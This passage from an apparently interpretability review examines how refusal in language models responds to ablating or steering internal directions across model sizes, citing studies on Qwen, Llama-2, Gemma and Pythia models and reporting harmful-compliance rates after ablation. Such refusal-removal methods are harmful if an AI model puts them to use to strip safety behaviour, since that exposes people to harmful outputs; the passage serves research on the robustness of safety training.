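Winninger ran compressed versions of the models on a laptop and chose layers by how well a classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests there. Arditi and colleagues instead chose a layer and token position by the effect of ablation. A layer that separates the requests well can still supply a poor vector for ablation, and in Llama-3.1 8B even neighbouring layers gave very different results. A wider search might therefore find a single effective direction in Qwen3 8B too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* showed that removing one direction lowers refusal in that model, even if that direction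 isn't enough on its own.

### Size, generation and reasoning

Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B are nearly the same size, yet ablating the difference-in-means vector led to harmful replies 65% of the time in the first and 7% in the second, so something other than size must account for most of that gap. Ablating one direction also worked in Qwen 72B in the 2024 study and in Qwen2.5 72B in tests by Siu and colleagues. Both models are about five times as large as Qwen3 14B.

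Reasoning is a plausible explanation. A Qwen3 model's chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and Winninger extracts his vectors at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning begins. He cites Yin and colleagues, who observed that reasoning models often recognise harmful intent while they reason but trigger the refusal only at the end. A vector taken before the reasoning may therefore capture the recognition of harm better than the later decision to refuse.

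But the 1.7B and 4B models reason too, and one direction controls much of their refusal. Reasoning could explain the difference between sizes only if its effect depends on size, for instance if larger models are better at recognizing harmful requests while reasoning. Running the same Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off would help test this. Comparing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two generations also differ in much of their other training.

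According to Winninger, Qwen3 starts its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it is going to refuse. This counts against the simplest version of the recipe explanation, in which the direction comes from preparing the first word that refusals share. If harmful and harmless requests lead to the same first word, preparing it can't distinguish them at the end of the prompt, yet the two smaller models still have a working direction there. The explanation could still hold, because Qwen3 models can also reply without reasoning and may have learned from refusals that start immediately.

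### More directions that work alone

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* also compares Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It studies concept cones, which are sets of directions that each control refusal. As the researchers increased a cone's dimension, its least effective directions weakened faster in the smaller models, so larger models appear to support higher-dimensional cones.

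This is closer to the opposite of Winninger's result, although the two sound similar. A higher-dimensional cone means that more directions work when ablated one at a time. In the larger Qwen3 models, none of the methods found a direction that worked well alone. A model with a large cone could be easy to control with a single vector, since there would be many to choose from.

The researchers suggest that larger models have room for more refusal directions because their residual streams are wider. Each token's vector has 5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. Five perpendicular directions would use only about 0.3% of the dimensions even in the smaller model, so a shortage of dimensions can't fully explain the difference between the models.

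A more plausible explanation for the larger cones is that refusal directions interfere less with other concepts in a wider residual stream. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.026 for 1,536 dimensions and 0.014 for 5,120. Ablating a refusal direction should therefore disturb unrelated concepts less in the wider stream, and the search penalises such disturbances. If this is right, the larger cones reflect the size of the space more than any change in how the model refuses.

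The cones could also be larger because the search is more flexible. It adjusts 5,120 numbers for each vector in the 14B model, which gives it more ways to find vectors that work. Comparing models within one family can't separate these possibilities, because width, depth and total size all change together.

### Weaker steering in Llama-2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, measured how strongly steering affects the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama-2 chat models. They gave each model a harmful request with two possible answers, one refusing and one complying. At each layer in turn, they computed a vector from the difference between the activations for the two answers, added or subtracted it, and recorded how much the probability of the refusing answer changed.

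The largest change they could produce was smaller in the larger models. They summarised the decline with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters, evidently in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B. Nearly all of the decline is between 7B and 13B, and the curve then levels off above zero. In the 2024 study, when the models had no system prompt, harmful compliance after ablation also fell between the first two sizes and then stayed level.

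The formula has three adjustable parameters and is fitted to only three models, so it would fit closely whether or not the true relationship was exponential. It therefore gives no basis for predicting the effect in a larger model.

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. The same result could come from how they set the vector's length, which was the average length of the differences between the paired activations. If activations are longer in larger models, a vector of that length may change them proportionally less. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 50 turns the activation by about 6 degrees, but an activation of length 100 turns by only about 3. They also changed one layer at a time, which is a smaller share of a deeper model. They leave stronger vectors and changes at several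 layers to future work.

Measuring the effect as a change in probability also makes a vector look weaker in a model that was more certain to refuse to begin with. Suppose that a vector lowers the log-odds of refusing by 3 in two models. The probability of refusing would fall from 95% to about 49% in one model, but only from 99.8% to about 96% in the other.

At all three sizes, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues suggest that RLHF has already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal, leaving less room to increase it further.

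*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) finds a similar decline at a finer scale. It compares four pairs of models with up to 72 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a smaller and a larger model from the same generation. The intervention changes a direction in the output of one attention head, one of many units that work in parallel within an attention layer. In every pair, the strongest head had a smaller effect in the larger model. If size made no difference, this would happen by chance in one of sixteen such sets of four pairs.

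This result is weak evidence about how many directions refusal needs. Larger models have more heads, and a hundred heads could each add a little along the same direction in the residual stream. No single head would matter much, but ablating the direction would remove all their contributions. The paper also reports that swapping activations between prompts remained informative where the effects of single heads weakened, so the mechanism hadn't disappeared.

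### Suppression that stays about the same

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a related behaviour in the same three Llama-2 models. They asked each model to complete a factual statement without saying a certain word, and compared prompts that ruled out the correct answer with prompts that ruled out some other word.

Ruling out the correct answer in the prompt reduced its odds by a factor of about 1,100 in the 7B model, 18,000 in the 13B and 6,000 in the 70B. To find which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers took the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs from runs where the prompt ruled out the correct answer and inserted them into runs where it did not. They needed 35 of these components to reproduce the full effect in the 7B model, 36 in the 13B and 34 in the 70B, although the larger models have many more components.

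Suppression did not weaken steadily or spread over more components as the models grew. However, the researchers kept only prompts on which ruling out the correct answer cut its odds at least a hundredfold. If they applied this filter to each model separately, it guaranteed a strong effect at every size.

Thirty-five components could all write along one direction or along many, so we also can't infer the number of directions from the number of components. The task is closer to obeying a cautious system prompt than to refusing because of safety training. Still, the result shows that one kind of suppression can keep a similar structure from 7 to 70 billion parameters, which makes it harder to argue that such mechanisms must become more diffuse with size.

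Wang and colleagues found one possible difference between model sizes. They could make the 7B and 13B models suppress the wrong word by adding an irrelevant mention of it to the instructions, but they found no way to do so in the 70B model. They note that they examined individual heads in detail only in the 7B model, so they may not have tried hard enough.

### Reports that larger models are easier to steer

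In a 2026 *Science* paper, Beaglehole and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Ali and colleagues. They found that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", as quoted in UC San Diego's announcement of the work.

Differences between the methods could reverse the trend. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes adding a vector at every layer, with a strength that varies by concept and model. A large model might respond poorly to a vector of fixed strength at one layer but well to vectors of adjusted strength at every layer.

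The *Science* finding also doesn't separate model size from generation, and newer Llama models were trained differently from older ones. Its 512 test concepts are fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and places someone might love. A larger model may have learned more about an obscure fear and portray it more convincingly when steered toward it. Refusing doesn't require that kind of knowledge, so the trend may not apply to refusal.

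In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show how much the method alone can change the result. They used the same 512 concepts and the same model, Llama-3.1 8B, throughout. With activations from the token position used in the earlier work, they could steer the model towards 49% of the concepts. Choosing the position separately for each layer raised this to 78%, and also changing how they computed the vectors raised it to about 95%.

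The best position also depended on the concept. All the candidates were fixed tokens that the chat format adds at the end of the prompt. Steering with one token worked for about 75% of the fears and 73% of the moods, while steering with another worked for about 10% of the fears and 99% of the moods. Someone who tested only fears with the second token would have concluded that the model was almost unsteerable.

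These differences within one model are large enough to produce a false trend with size. If a fixed method suits a 70B model better than an 8B one, the larger model will look more steerable. A better method can then remove the difference, because when the smaller model already responds to 95% of the concepts, the larger one can do only slightly better.

The best layers to steer also vary between models. Davarmanesh and colleagues got the best results in Llama-3.1 8B by steering all layers. In Llama-3.3 70B, they did best with about 70 layers and nearly as well with half of them. Information about the concepts was concentrated in the earlier layers of that model but in the later layers of the larger Qwen models they examined. Choosing layers at the same relative depth in every model could therefore make steering less effective in some of them.

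The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because their developers trained them all on the same text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts 5 of 23 groups of concepts as steerable in the 160-million-parameter model and 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion one. The average effect of steering rose about 3.4-fold, and both the count and the effect levelled off from 2.8 billion parameters. The count is based on a measure that predicts steering success, not on success itself, though the two correlate at 0.86 to 0.91. The result shows that size can make concepts easier to steer, but these are small base models, so it does not show what happens to refusal in large chat models.

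### How much strength explains

Different choices of steering strength could explain some of the remaining disagreement. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steered three chat models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, towards 150 concepts at a range of strengths. Success rose and then fell as strength increased, because weak steering left the reply unchanged and excessive steering spoiled it. The useful range varied with the model, concept, prompt and method.

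Suppose a small model responds best at a steering strength of 4 and a larger one at 8. Testing both at 4 would make steering seem to weaken with size, while testing both at 8 would make it seem to improve. A fair comparison requires finding the best strength for each model. This problem affects the results of Ali and colleagues but not the ablation results in Qwen3, because ablating a direction doesn't depend on the vector's length.

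Steering may fail in larger models even at the best strength. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal forum post, describes attempts to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, which is a kind of falcon, is an owl. At each steering strength, the model also had to answer five simple coding questions. The smaller models said "owl" while they could still answer the coding questions, but the larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl", so no strength worked for them.

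The post attributes this mainly to the task. Larger models may recall well-known facts redundantly across many layers, so that a single vector can't override them. Refusal could become similarly redundant, which would fit the toy model with three equal contributions, but the post doesn't test this. Several commenters object that the method was too simple. One reports that a different kind of steering showed no clear decline across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

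Neither method nor strength fully explains the Qwen3 result. Four ways of finding directions all gave weak single-direction effects in the 8B model. They shared some choices, such as compressed weights, so they may also share a flaw. But Winninger used much the same set-up for Qwen2.5 7B, where one direction worked. The difference in training between the two generations is a better explanation for that gap, though the evidence doesn't yet show that reasoning in particular is responsible.

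### Beyond 72 billion parameters

These experiments test refusal by ablation or addition only in models with up to 72 billion parameters, none of which is a frontier model released in 2026. UC San Diego notes that Beaglehole and colleagues could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and the model's replies then focused on the bridge. One feature can therefore strongly influence a commercial model. But mentioning a bridge is very different from refusing a request, and Anthropic hasn't published the model's size.

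The existing results give no clear prediction for larger models. Results from the 70B and 72B models suggest that ablating one direction would still work in a larger model, although adding it might have less effect. The Qwen3 results suggest that ablation could fail even in much smaller models. Today's frontier models are newer than the thirteen models in the 2024 study and usually reason before they reply, so in those respects they are more like Qwen3.
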